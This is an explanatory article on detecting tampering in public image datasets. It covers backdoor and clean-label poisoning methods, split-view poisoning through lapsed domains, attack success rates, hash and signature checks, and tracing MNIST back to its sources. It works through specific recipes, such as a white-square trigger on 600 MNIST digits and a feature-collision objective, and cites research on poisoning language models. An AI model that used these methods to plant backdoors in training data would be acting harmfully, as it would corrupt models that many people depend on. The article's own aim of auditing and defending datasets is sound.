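# How to tell whether a public image dataset has already been tampered with

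## How image datasets are built and how they can be tampered with

An image dataset is a collection of pictures, each paired with a label ("cat") or a caption ("a cat asleep on a sofa"). A computer vision model learns from these pairs to connect what an image shows with words. Research groups mostly train their models on one of a small number of public datasets instead of collecting their own. They then report how well the models do on a common set of test images, so that results can be compared across groups. A public dataset that many groups use in this way is called a benchmark dataset.

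Someone who alters a benchmark dataset can affect every model trained on it. Poisoning means deliberately altering training data so that models trained on it misbehave in a way the attacker chose. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor can do well on every ordinary test, so good scores do not show that its training data was clean.

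### Archives and lists of links

MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are fixed archives. Their maintainers packaged the images with the labels, and every user downloads the same files. MNIST holds 70,000 small grayscale images of handwritten digits and is used mainly for teaching and quick tests of new methods. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog, ship and airplane; 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. The version of ImageNet that most papers use has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) repeats an estimate that labelling ImageNet cost several million dollars.

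Developers also use large public datasets for a first stage of training, then adjust ("fine-tune") the model on a smaller private collection. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) call this the prevailing trend in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*. A fault in the public data can therefore end up in a product whose makers never looked at that data, although in the paper's experiments fine-tuning on clean images removed most of a backdoor's effect.

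Conceptual Captions and the LAION collections are link-based datasets, which list web addresses and captions but contain no images. Carlini's talk slides, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, show part of such a list, in which one address is paired with the caption "a very typical bus station". To get the images, the user runs a program that visits each address and saves whatever picture it returns. The datasets are distributed as links partly because of their size. Conceptual Captions, from 2018, lists 3.3 million images, LAION-400M lists 408 million, and LAION-5B lists about five billion, which would fill several hundred terabytes. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives these figures and cites privacy and copyright as further reasons for distributing links. Software extracted the captions from the web pages automatically,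 and there are too many pairs for anyone to check by eye.

Researchers use these lists largely to train models with CLIP, a method that learns from image-caption pairs to match pictures with text. A CLIP model turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers called a representation. Training makes the representations of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. To classify a new picture, the user writes the candidate classes as short texts ("a photo of an apple") and picks the text whose representation is closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on that set of classes.

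The two formats pose different problems for an auditor. People who download an archive can check whether their copies match, but two users who downloaded LAION-400M a year apart may well have different images, even though both followed the published list of URLs correctly.

### Where someone could alter the data

The first place where someone can tamper with a dataset is the website where an image appears. Anyone can put a picture with a misleading caption on the web and wait for a crawler to find it. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who uploads between one and 10,000 such pairs and cannot ensure that any of them ends up in the dataset.

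Maintainers then collect the images, which can be slow. COYO-700M, another link-based dataset, took nearly a year to gather. Maintainers run automatic filters at this stage, for instance to remove duplicate images, but they designed them to catch junk, not deliberate tampering. Carlini and Terzis point out that adding a little random noise to each copy gets it past an exact-match check. Datasets like ImageNet are then labelled, and at this stage an annotator, or anyone with access to the label file, can change an image's class without changing its pixels.

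After a dataset is released, anyone who can write to the server hosting the archive can replace it. Other people host copies, called mirrors, which are often resized or repacked in a handier format, and anyone who downloads from a mirror is trusting the person who repacked it. An attacker on the network can also swap files during an unencrypted download, and the download program itself could be the source of the tampering. Many users rely on the same program. When Carlini and colleagues logged requests to addresses from ten link-based datasets, 77% of the traffic carried an identifier built into one tool, img2dataset.

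A link-based dataset can be tampered with even after release, because each new user downloads the images from the original sites. An attacker who buys a lapsed web domain can serve later users a picture that the maintainers never saw, which is called split-view poisoning.

The point of entry limits what an attacker can do. The new owner of a lapsed domain can change the picture but not the caption, which the maintainers fixed in the published list. A labeller can change the label but not the picture. Someone who controls the host or the mirror can change both and, unlike someone who uploads pictures to the open web, can choose which of 50,000 images to change.

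### Kinds of alteration

The simplest way to tamper with a dataset is to change its labels. If an attacker relabels enough images at random, a model trained on the dataset becomes less accurate, and somebody may notice. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports this loss of accuracy on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. But an attacker can also choose which labels to falsify. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes using false labels alone to put a backdoor in CIFAR-10 models, with only a slight drop in ordinary accuracy. Because the images themselves are unchanged, comparing them with the originals would not reveal the attack.

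The classic backdoor combines a visible trigger with a changed label. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a digit classifier that misclassified images with a small mark in the corner, and a traffic-sign classifier that labeled a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

Suppose an attacker wants a digit classifier to answer "1" whenever an image contains a white square. They take 600 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, none of them ones, turn a nine-pixel square in the bottom right corner of each image white, and relabel all 600 as "1". The poisoning rate, the share of the dataset that the attacker has altered, is 1%. The training set still contains thousands of unmarked sevens labeled "7", so a model trained on it learns what a seven looks like. The set also contains some sevens labeled "1", which differ from the others only in having the white square. The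 easiest way to fit both groups is to learn the digits and treat the square as overriding evidence for "1". The test images have no square, so accuracy on them stays normal. Later the attacker adds the square to new digits, and the share of these that the model classifies as "1" is the attack success rate.

Truong and colleagues write the general recipe for such an image as

p = ((1 − α)x + αt) ⊙ (1 − m) + x ⊙ m

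where x is the original image, t the trigger, α the strength of the trigger, and m a mask that equals 1 wherever the original stays untouched (⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel). In the digit example α is 1 and m is 0 on nine pixels only, so those nine take the trigger's value and the rest keep their own. With α at 0.1 and m at 0 everywhere, the trigger becomes a faint pattern across the whole picture. One of the triggers they tested was a ripple of this kind, and it was among the two most effective on CIFAR-10.

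Ordinary accuracy gives little warning of such tampering. In the 2026 tests, the backdoors changed accuracy on MNIST by at most 1.15 percentage points, and they worked at least 96.67% of the time across both datasets. Truong and colleagues likewise found that their models scored almost the same on poisoned and clean validation images.

A person leafing through the 600 altered digits would notice a seven with the label "1". Clean-label poisoning removes that clue, because every altered image still carries a label or caption that looks correct. One such method, feature collision, starts from a base image x_b, say a frog, and a target image x_t, say an airplane, and searches for a picture x that minimises

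‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²

Here f gives a model's representation of an image. The first term pulls the new picture's representation towards the airplane's, and the second keeps its pixels close to the frog's. The result should look like a frog and carry the label "frog", but have a representation close to the airplane's, so that training stretches the "frog" region until it covers the airplane too. These "clean-label" attacks are meant to produce images that still match their labels, but they don't always succeed. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) re-creates several of them and shows one "cat" too distorted for anyone to recognise.

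Feature collision is also an example of poisoning aimed at a single image. It uses no trigger. The model misclassifies one particular picture of an airplane and behaves normally on other images, so someone inspecting the trained model would have to guess which picture to test. In datasets of captioned images, this kind of attack needs no optimisation. Carlini and Terzis pair copies of the target picture with many different captions about, for instance, basketball, and add the pairs to the training data.

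Altering a test set distorts comparisons between models rather than what the models learn. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so 50 of them account for half a percentage point of accuracy. Suppose someone picks 50 images that model A gets wrong and model B gets right, and changes their labels to A's answers. A's measured accuracy rises by half a point and B's falls by the same amount, so the gap between them shifts by a full point, which can be enough to reverse the ranking of two strong models.

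### How few altered images are enough

In their main experiment, Carlini and colleagues tried to make a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M misclassify chosen pictures. They picked ten ImageNet classes and, for each one, found 1,000 entries in the dataset that had the class name in the caption and an image hosted on a web domain that was for sale. Buying the domains for all ten classes would have cost no more than $1,000 in total. In their own local copy of the data, they replaced all 1,000 images for each class with a single unrelated picture and left the captions unchanged. This altered 0.00025% of the dataset per class. After training, the model assigned the chosen picture to the intended class in six of the ten cases.

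Their second aim was to make the filter that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion flag harmless pictures as unsafe. The filter compares an image's CLIP representation with a list of forbidden concepts. They again used ten pictures and 1,000 replacements for each, this time in entries that LAION's metadata marked as unsafe. The success rate was above 90% according to the paper's main text, but 90% according to the appendix, which would be nine of the ten pictures.

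These figures come from a single training run, because training CLIP on LAION-400M is expensive, so we don't know how much the result would vary between runs. All twenty attacks shared that run, and the training data included about 20,000 altered images, roughly 0.005% of the dataset. The attacks targeted individual pictures and did not create a trigger that would work on any image.

Carlini and Terzis had earlier measured both kinds of attack on Conceptual Captions, with control over both the captions and the images. Adding three pairs to three million was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 40% of the time. A backdoor needed about a hundred times as many pairs, working 50% of the time with 300 altered pairs (0.01% of the data). This difference makes sense because a picture that appears nowhere else in the data has no other captions to contradict the false ones, whereas a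 trigger must override whatever else is in the image.

More recently, Yao and colleagues altered only the captions. They trained a model on one million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, gave each of 24 target pictures 35 carefully written false captions, and succeeded with 23 of the 24 (95.83%). They also planted a textual backdoor with 100 altered pairs. When they added the nonsense word "zx" to a search phrase, the model returned a picture of a boat as its first result 92.66% of the time.

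Attacks on labelled datasets usually poison a much larger share of the images. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a standard test suite for backdoor attacks and defences, uses poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. The low end of that range is often too low for a simple trigger to work. In *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023), the BadNets attack on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, succeeded about 5% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.2% and about 60% at a rate of 1%.

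Even those numbers depend heavily on who does the testing and how. Schwarzschild and colleagues first repeated four published attacks, two with triggers and two without, under conditions close to the original ones, and the attacks succeeded 69% to 92% of the time. Several of those conditions favoured the attacker. Some of the original experiments used only one pair of classes, poisoned the data only for the last stage of training, or left out the random flips and crops that most people apply to training images. The group then tested every attack with 500 altered images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, no pixel changed by more than 8 of its 255 levels, targets drawn at random, and a model trained from scratch. All four attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time, and a newer one, Witches' Brew, succeeded 26% of the time. This common test covered only subtle alterations, so its results do not apply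 to crude triggers with changed labels, but they are a good reason to distrust a success rate measured only in a paper's own set-up.

Some attacks, at the other extreme, need almost no altered images. *WPDA* (2024) reports an effective backdoor from two poisoned images in CIFAR-10, or 0.004%. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that one is enough under certain conditions. Their attacker picks a random direction in the space of all possible images. When images have many pixels, this direction is almost at right angles to every real image, so the real images have little influence on how the model responds along it. A single strong poisoned example can then determine that response. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a scaled copy of the example to any input. The attack worked in their tests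 on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The drawback for the attacker is a conspicuous trigger. For CIFAR-10, the trigger that Peinemann and colleagues added to each input was about four times as large as the largest normal image, and they did not study whether anyone would notice. When few training images carry the trigger, the *WPDA* attack also strengthens it at the time of use. This is a problem for an auditor, because the conspicuous part appears only in the attacker's later inputs, which are not in the dataset.

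Results from 2025 and 2026 on newer kinds of model do not settle on one threshold:

- For models that answer questions about images, *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that visual triggers which did poorly at 1% became reliable at about 5%.
- In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three kinds of trigger all failed to take hold in a model of the same family at 0.1%.
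- For image generators, *TooBad* (2026) reports 68.4% success at 0.2% and 93% at 1%, in a range where the rival methods never worked at all.

Both experiments on question-answering models planted the backdoor during fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about models trained on a poisoned dataset from the start.

Studies also disagree about whether the share of poisoned data is the right thing to measure. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison language models of very different sizes, although the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that the percentage mattered instead for another attack on language models. In that study, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had as much effect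 as 4,000 among 10,000. For images, Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoning rate at 1% while changing the dataset's size, and the attacks' success varied with no consistent trend.

It is probably safest to give both the number of altered items and their share of the dataset. The 500 images in the CIFAR-10 test and the 1,000 per target in LAION-400M are similar counts, but their shares differ by a factor of about 4,000. An auditor of either dataset is looking for roughly a few hundred to a thousand altered items, and in LAION-400M they are among 408 million.

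### Three questions to keep apart

"Has someone tampered with this dataset?" can mean three things, and evidence that answers one of them may have no bearing on the others.

An auditor can tell whether a copy of a dataset has changed since release by comparing it with the files the maintainers published, if a trustworthy record of those files exists. Such a record is easy to make for an archive. For a link-based dataset, the maintainers may have published only addresses and captions, so there may be no original set of images to compare with.

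A copy of a dataset can match the published archive bit for bit and still contain 600 images of digits with a white square in the corner, if an attacker tampered with the data before its release, whether at the source site, during collection or during labelling. To detect this, an auditor has to check the places the images came from or look for traces of tampering in the images and labels themselves.

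Wrong labels, duplicates and odd marks get into large image collections without any attacker. A tired annotator can give a picture the same wrong label that a hostile one would, and some patterns act as triggers although nobody planted them. It is therefore rarely possible to tell from the files alone whether an alteration was deliberate. Showing that it was takes further evidence, such as many errors that all serve one purpose, or a record of who made the change and when.

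## Checking copies against published hashes

The easiest check on a dataset is to compare a copy's cryptographic hash with the published one, which shows whether the copy has changed since the hash was recorded. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing any bit of the file gives a different string. Hash checks work well for archives such as CIFAR-10, but less well for datasets distributed as links, because many images on the web change for innocent reasons.

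### What a match proves

The maintainer runs the finished file x through a hash function H and publishes the result, H(x). With SHA-256, this is a string of 64 hexadecimal digits, whatever the size of the file. A user who downloads a file x′ computes H(x′) on their own machine and compares the two strings. The files are different if the strings differ, and for all practical purposes identical bit for bit if the strings match. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and nobody has ever found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

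Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a version of the dataset in which each file holds 10,000 pictures and each picture takes up 3,073 bytes, one for the label and the rest for the pixels. Relabelling one frog as an airplane changes only one of the file's 30,730,000 bytes but gives the file a completely different hash, so a user can detect the change without suspecting any particular image. The hash doesn't show which image changed, but anyone who finds a copy that matches the published hash can compare the two files byte by byte and list every difference.

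A match shows that a copy is identical to the version somebody hashed, but not that this version was clean. Suppose the 600 digits with a white square were already in the MNIST archive when the maintainers computed its hash. Every user's copy would match the hash and still contain the backdoor. To check for tampering before the first hash, an auditor has to rely on older records of where the images came from.

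Where the hash is kept also matters. Krizhevsky's page and ImageNet's download page for its 2012 challenge both list hashes beside the downloads. An intruder who can replace an archive on such a server can probably also edit the web page so that the hash matches the altered archive. Copies of the hash on other servers can expose the change. PRACE's *README Benchmarks*, a file kept by a European supercomputing partnership, has the same hash for CIFAR-10 as Krizhevsky's page, and so does the source code of torchvision, a popular package for loading image data. An intruder would have to change all three to escape notice. The other two hashes may well have been copied from Krizhevsky's page, though, so their agreement doesn't provide three independent checks of the original data.

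### MD5 and SHA-256

The hashes on both download pages come from MD5, an older function with 32-digit output. Cryptographers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash, and an ordinary computer can now do it, but whoever makes the pair has to design both files. There is still no practical way to make a different file that matches the MD5 hash of an existing one, such as the CIFAR-10 archive.

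The weakness of MD5 is little help to an outsider who breaks into a mirror today. But a dishonest maintainer could use it to prepare a clean archive and a poisoned one with the same hash, then show the clean one to reviewers and serve the poisoned one to selected users. As far as anyone knows, SHA-256 prevents this.

### What the download tools check

Most users leave the comparison to software. Torchvision is part of PyTorch, a family of tools for training models. Its developers put the hashes in the code, so users get them separately from the data. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.cifar* contains an MD5 hash for the CIFAR-10 archive and one for each data file inside it. Torchvision checks the archive when it downloads it and checks the files inside every time a user loads the dataset, so it would also detect changes made to those files on the user's own disk.

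The check does not preserve evidence of tampering. If a file fails, the program shows the same error as for a missing file, "Dataset not found or corrupted". If automatic downloading is on, the user doesn't see even this error, because the program unpacks a fresh copy over the altered one and continues.

ImageNet gets less protection. Users have to download the archives themselves, and PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.imagenet* shows that torchvision checks an archive's MD5 hash only when unpacking it. If a folder of unpacked training images already exists, torchvision uses them without checking them. A laboratory that keeps one unpacked copy on a shared disk would get no warning if somebody changed a few hundred images.

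PyTorch's shared download code, *torchvision / datasets / utils.py*, has a comment that the MD5 check is not "for cryptography". The developers presumably meant it to catch damaged downloads. But when an encrypted download fails, the code retries over an unencrypted connection, where the MD5 hash is the only protection against someone altering the file in transit. It is probably good enough, since the attacker would have to make the altered file match an existing hash.

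The loader in Keras' *CIFAR10 small images classification dataset* instead checks the same archive against a 64-digit hash, the length that SHA-256 produces. TensorFlow's dataset library has a setting that stores the hashes of downloaded files instead of checking them. Someone has to create the first record, but a hash stored this way can only confirm that a later copy matches what the server sent that day.

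A check can fail for a mundane reason. In *TFDS cannot load EMNIST dataset*, davidshen reported a failure with a collection of handwritten characters. The file should have been more than 500 megabytes, but the program got one of 110 kilobytes. The link was outdated and led to the home page of NIST, the US standards institute, which is presumably what the program had saved.

### Lapsed domains

An archive has at least one file to hash, but a link-based dataset depends on other people's websites, whose owners only lease their domain names. If an owner stops paying for a name, anyone can register it, so lapsed domains are the simplest route to split-view poisoning.

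Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could change by buying expired domains. They looked up every domain name from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked whether a registrar offered the name for sale, leaving out names that squatters already held. They ranked the available domains by images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset a buyer could control for $1,000. Three of the datasets (PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face) pair photographs of people with their names, and the rest pair images with captions.

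| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | For sale within $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
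| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |

The paper's text gives a slightly different range for the last column, 0.02% to 0.79%. These shares are small, but the attacks also use only a small share of a dataset. At July 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of each dataset cost less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M that is about 41,000 images, roughly forty times as many as the group replaced for each target in its CLIP experiment. Not all of them would be useful, because the attacker cannot choose the captions.

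Older lists tend to have more dead domains, so the shares for these ten have probably grown since 2022. The group also tested a new list, COYO-700M, on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would already buy expired domains hosting 0.1% of the images. Gathering the data had taken so long that some of the first domains had expired before the list came out.

An attack of this kind affects only people who download the images after the swap, so Carlini and colleagues also estimated how many people still download them. They bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with "not found" so that nobody received a false image. The domains received about 15 million requests a month, many from search engines and other crawlers. To identify real downloads, the group counted an internet address only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the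 purchased domains, contacted all six domains, and sent at least half of its requests for that dataset. For Conceptual Captions, these criteria reduced the count from 2,401 addresses in a month to 64.

By this count, more than 800 downloads in six months could have included poisoned images. The true number may be higher, since the count misses users who spread a download over several machines. People also rarely download the billion-image lists whole, and the smaller selections they take can contain poisoned images too.

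### Hashing every image

The direct defence is for the maintainers to publish a hash of each image beside its address and caption. The download program then discards any image whose hash doesn't match. If the maintainers computed the hashes before the attacker took over the domain, this stops split-view poisoning completely.

Checking hashes can also reject images that have changed for harmless reasons. Carlini and colleagues compared the original Conceptual Captions files, downloaded in 2018, with a fresh download from 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A website may re-encode its pictures to save space, crop them, or replace them with sharper versions, and each of these changes the hash even when a person would see no difference. A user who insisted on exact matches would keep 38% of the images still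 online and a third of the original dataset.

The 1.8 million mismatches are almost useless to an auditor on their own. Carlini and Terzis needed 300 altered pairs to plant a backdoor in a model trained on Conceptual Captions. If an attacker had put 300 images into this dataset, only one in 6,000 mismatches would come from the attack. Strict checking lets a user avoid an attack, but it doesn't show whether there was one. To find out, the auditor needs further evidence, such as a domain that has changed owners.

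### Perceptual hashes

Perceptual hashes are meant to ignore harmless changes. In a simple version, the program shrinks a picture to an 8×8 grid of grey squares and writes a 1 for each square lighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one. Two pictures count as the same if their 64 digits differ in only a few places. Re-encoding a photograph changes nearly every byte of the file but hardly affects the brightness of a whole square, so the digits stay the same. The COYO-700M maintainers published a perceptual hash of this type, called pHash, with their list.

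This tolerance also helps an attacker. In a 256×256 picture, each square of the grid covers 1,024 pixels. Turning nine of them white shifts the square's average by less than 1% of the brightness range, which seldom changes a digit of the hash. A small trigger in the corner can therefore pass the check without the attacker trying to evade it.

Replacing the whole picture takes more work. The attacker starts with the picture they want the model to train on and adjusts its pixels until its 64-digit hash matches the original's. This search is infeasible with SHA-256 because any change to the pixels scrambles the entire hash, so the attacker can't tell whether they are getting closer to a match. A perceptual hash changes gradually, so they can. Carlini and colleagues cite several published attacks on perceptual hashes and conclude that switching to these hashes would save more of the data but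 would not meaningfully prevent poisoning.

That conclusion applies to a careful attacker. In the group's own CLIP experiment, one unrelated picture replaced 1,000 different images, and a perceptual hash would have flagged nearly all of the replacements. Perceptual hashing can therefore shorten a list of 1.8 million mismatches, but passing the check doesn't show that an image is clean.

### Who publishes image hashes, and who checks them

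Of the datasets Carlini and colleagues studied, only PubFig and FaceScrub had cryptographic hashes of their images when the study began, and PubFig's maintainers had added theirs in a later version. Neither dataset had an official download program. Of the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset, only one could check the hashes. The FaceScrub program did so automatically, while PubFig users had to run a separate script.

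One version of LAION-5B also had hashes, but they covered only the text of each address and caption. Such a hash can show that nobody has edited the list, but not that the picture at the address is still the same. The hash column is easy to misread. On the page of a LAION selection of high-resolution images, qqlu1992 (2023) asked in *hash in the metadata* how to check the hash there, and nobody has replied.

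Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem. Six now publish image hashes: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. They also added an option to check the hashes to img2dataset, the most popular download program, and backed them up on a separate server. Three large web datasets released after the first version of the paper (MMC4-FF, RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes.

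Sources disagree about which hash function the LAION lists use. Carlini and colleagues give SHA-256, while LAION (2024), the non-profit organisation that maintains the lists, mentions MD5 and SHA-1. Both MD5 and SHA-1 have known collisions, SHA-1 since 2017. An attacker could exploit a collision only by controlling an image before LAION hashed it. They would make a harmless picture and a poisoned one with the same hash, wait for LAION to record the hash, and then replace the harmless picture with the poisoned one.

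A bigger concern is that the hashes are newer than the datasets. LAION computed them in early 2023, in response to the Carlini paper, but LAION-400M dates from 2021 and LAION-5B draws on web pages collected up to September 2022. If someone bought a domain and swapped a picture after its page was collected but before LAION computed the hashes, the list contains the hash of the poisoned picture, and the original would fail the check.

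LAION later used the hashes to remove links to child sexual abuse material from LAION-5B, which it had withdrawn in December 2023 after a Stanford researcher found such links. Child-protection organisations supplied about 16 million hashes of known images and links, the researcher supplied more, and LAION removed 2,236 matching entries without opening any of the files. It released the result in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. This method finds only files that somebody has already identified, so an attacker can evade it by making new poisoned images for each attack.

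heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* reported that the new release again pairs addresses with image hashes. LAION states that the hashes keep out unknown images when people assemble the dataset from its links. This only works if people check the hashes, and Beaumont's *img2dataset* (2021) doesn't do so unless the user asks. Its manual describes checking as an option for those who "want to be extra safe", with a warning that some of the rejected images are still good. The program computes SHA-256 hashes by default, so users with a list of MD5 hashes also have to change that setting.

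By default, the program hashes each image as it arrives from the website and saves the hash alongside the picture. It then normally resizes and re-encodes the picture, so nobody can recompute the original hash from the stored copy. An auditor could still compare the saved hashes with the maintainers' list years later. Two groups that downloaded the same dataset at different times could also compare their hashes to narrow down when an image changed. Neither comparison would show whether someone had altered the stored pictures after the download.

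People still use these lists. In June 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts them, showed 4,269 downloads in a month for the English-language part of LAION's Re-LAION-5B. In March it showed 2,577 for LAION's Re-LAION-400M. These figures count downloads of the lists, and we don't know how many users went on to fetch the images or check them. Neither page had a dataset card, where maintainers would normally explain what a column of hashes covers. LAION last updated the English-language list in July 2024. Hugging Face keeps a history of each list's versions, so a user can see whether LAION has edited it, but that history doesn't cover the images, which still come from the original websites.

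### Signatures and public logs

A digital signature can reveal tampering even when an intruder replaces both the data and the published hash. The maintainer uses a secret key to compute the signature from the file's hash, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An intruder on the download server could upload a new archive and edit the web page, but the check would fail because the intruder can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. Users have to get the public key from a source they trust, and a maintainer can still sign a poisoned dataset without knowing it.

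*AI Data Security* (2025), published by the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that maintainers sign the original data and that whoever makes a later change sign the new version. With those signatures, an auditor who found a suspicious label could look up who had changed it. The report also advises using signature methods that a future quantum computer could not break. For the older benchmarks, Krizhevsky's page and ImageNet's public download page offer MD5 hashes but no signatures, and torchvision's loaders for the two datasets don't check for any.

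Even with a signed list, a dishonest maintainer, or a thief with the secret key, can still sign two versions and send the poisoned one to selected users. To prevent this, Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs modelled on certificate transparency. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and certificate transparency requires issuers to enter these in public logs, where anyone can look for false ones. Nobody can change or remove an entry without being noticed.

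To build a log, the program hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left at the top. Changing any entry changes the top hash, so two users with the same top hash have the same list. The operator can prove that an entry is in the log by supplying one hash per level. For the 408 million entries of LAION-400M, that would be 29 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

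A log for a dataset would record each image's address, caption and hash. Everyone could then confirm that they had received the same list, and outsiders could check it for wrong captions and lapsed domains. Carlini and colleagues would like similar logs for download programs, so that nobody could secretly give a few users a doctored version. They only sketch the idea, though, and a log would preserve poisoned entries along with clean ones.

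### The 2025 government guidance

The agencies recommend much more than signatures. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, which announced the recommendations on 22 May 2025, addresses defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. The guidance is advisory, and the academic groups that maintain most benchmark datasets are not its main audience.

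For link-based datasets, NSA, CISA, FBI and international partners largely adopt the defence that Carlini and colleagues proposed. Maintainers should publish a hash for every image, and users should check each image against its hash during the download and discard any that fail. The agencies say maintainers should also download the images again from time to time, inspect any that have changed, and remove or flag them. For Conceptual Captions, this would have meant inspecting 1.8 million images by 2023, which would take one person 2,500 hours at five seconds per image. The agencies don't estimate this work, or how much harmless data users would lose by discarding images that fail the check.

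They also ask maintainers to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained nothing malicious when they published it. A hash can't support that statement, so anyone who signs it will need other evidence.

An organisation should keep the data it already holds in a signed database that accepts new entries but no edits. Anyone who permanently resizes or crops an image should store the result as a new entry with a note of the change. Before each training run, the organisation should verify the database's certificate. If verification fails, it should stop the run and search the whole database for changes. This would protect unpacked ImageNet folders, which torchvision does not verify.

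The agencies offer the least help with raw web crawls, where no maintainer ever settled on an original version to hash. They suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. They advise organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it for now. They call it "impractical to prescribe precise methods" for filtering malicious material out of datasets this large.

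## Tracing benchmark images back to their sources

Comparing hashes can't reveal a change made before the first hash existed. To look for one, an auditor needs the dataset's provenance, the record of where each image came from and how it was processed before it entered the dataset. With that record and a copy of the source images, the auditor can repeat the processing and compare the results with the published files. Researchers have matched all of MNIST's training images, all of CIFAR-10 and more than a third of ImageNet's training images with older sources, though none was looking for tampering.

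### Rebuilding MNIST from older scans

The digits in MNIST come from a larger collection of handwriting that NIST released in the early 1990s. MNIST's creators took scans of digits written by Census Bureau employees and high school students, shrank each one to fit a 20×20 box and centred it in a 28×28 image. The exact steps were later lost, along with 50,000 of the 60,000 test digits, which the creators never distributed.

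Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, tried to recreate the steps that produced MNIST and trace each digit back to the person who wrote it. They began with two paragraphs in a 1994 paper. The paragraphs explain fairly precisely which scans to use, but following them gave one zero too many and one eight too few. The paragraphs are vaguer about how to crop a scan, which stray specks to ignore and how to round the position of the centre. Yadav and Bottou found one missing detail in the old code of Lush, a software system with roots at Bell Laboratories. Its method for shrinking an image calculates exactly how much each old pixel overlaps each new one.

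The first reconstruction worked much like MNIST for training models, but the pair couldn't reliably tell which new digit corresponded to which old one. Many handwritten digits have similar shapes, so they had to match the grey pixels along the edges of the strokes. They found that the lightest zero in each set was the same digit, and adjusted the centring and shrinking until its grey pixels agreed. After that they could measure the distance between an original a and a reconstruction b,

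d(a, b) = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

where the sum runs over all the pixels. They allowed for small shifts, and an assignment algorithm paired up the two training sets to make the distances as small as possible overall. The worst pairs showed them which steps were still wrong. They also found that the surplus zero was a duplicate, which MNIST's creators had noticed and removed. They corrected the steps, paired the digits again and went through several more versions before stopping.

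In the final version, the median distance between an original training digit and its reconstruction was 8.7, and the largest was 17.3. Changing a single pixel from black to white would give a distance of 255. No pixel differed by more than 3 levels out of 255. These figures leave out whole-pixel shifts, which affected 147 of the 60,000 training digits. A shift happens when a digit's centre of gravity is so close to the boundary between two pixels that a tiny error changes the rounding.

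### What the MNIST match can expose

If the 600 digits with a white square in the corner had been in MNIST from the start, each would differ from its reconstruction by nine pixels that were white instead of black. That is a distance of √9 × 255 = 765, more than forty times the largest that Yadav and Bottou found, 17.3. The comparison would also reveal much fainter triggers. A ripple blended in at a strength of 0.1 can change a pixel by about 25 levels, and even the subtle attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues compared could change one by up to 8. To hide among the reconstruction errors, an attacker would have had to change no pixel by more than 3 levels, and could have changed only about 33 pixels by that much before the total distance exceeded 17.3.

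The order of the digits is further evidence. Among the first 58,100 training images, the even-numbered ones are the digits written by 250 particular students, in random order. All the other training images are NIST's scans 0 to 30,949, in their original order. Adding a digit from elsewhere or leaving one out would have broken this pattern.

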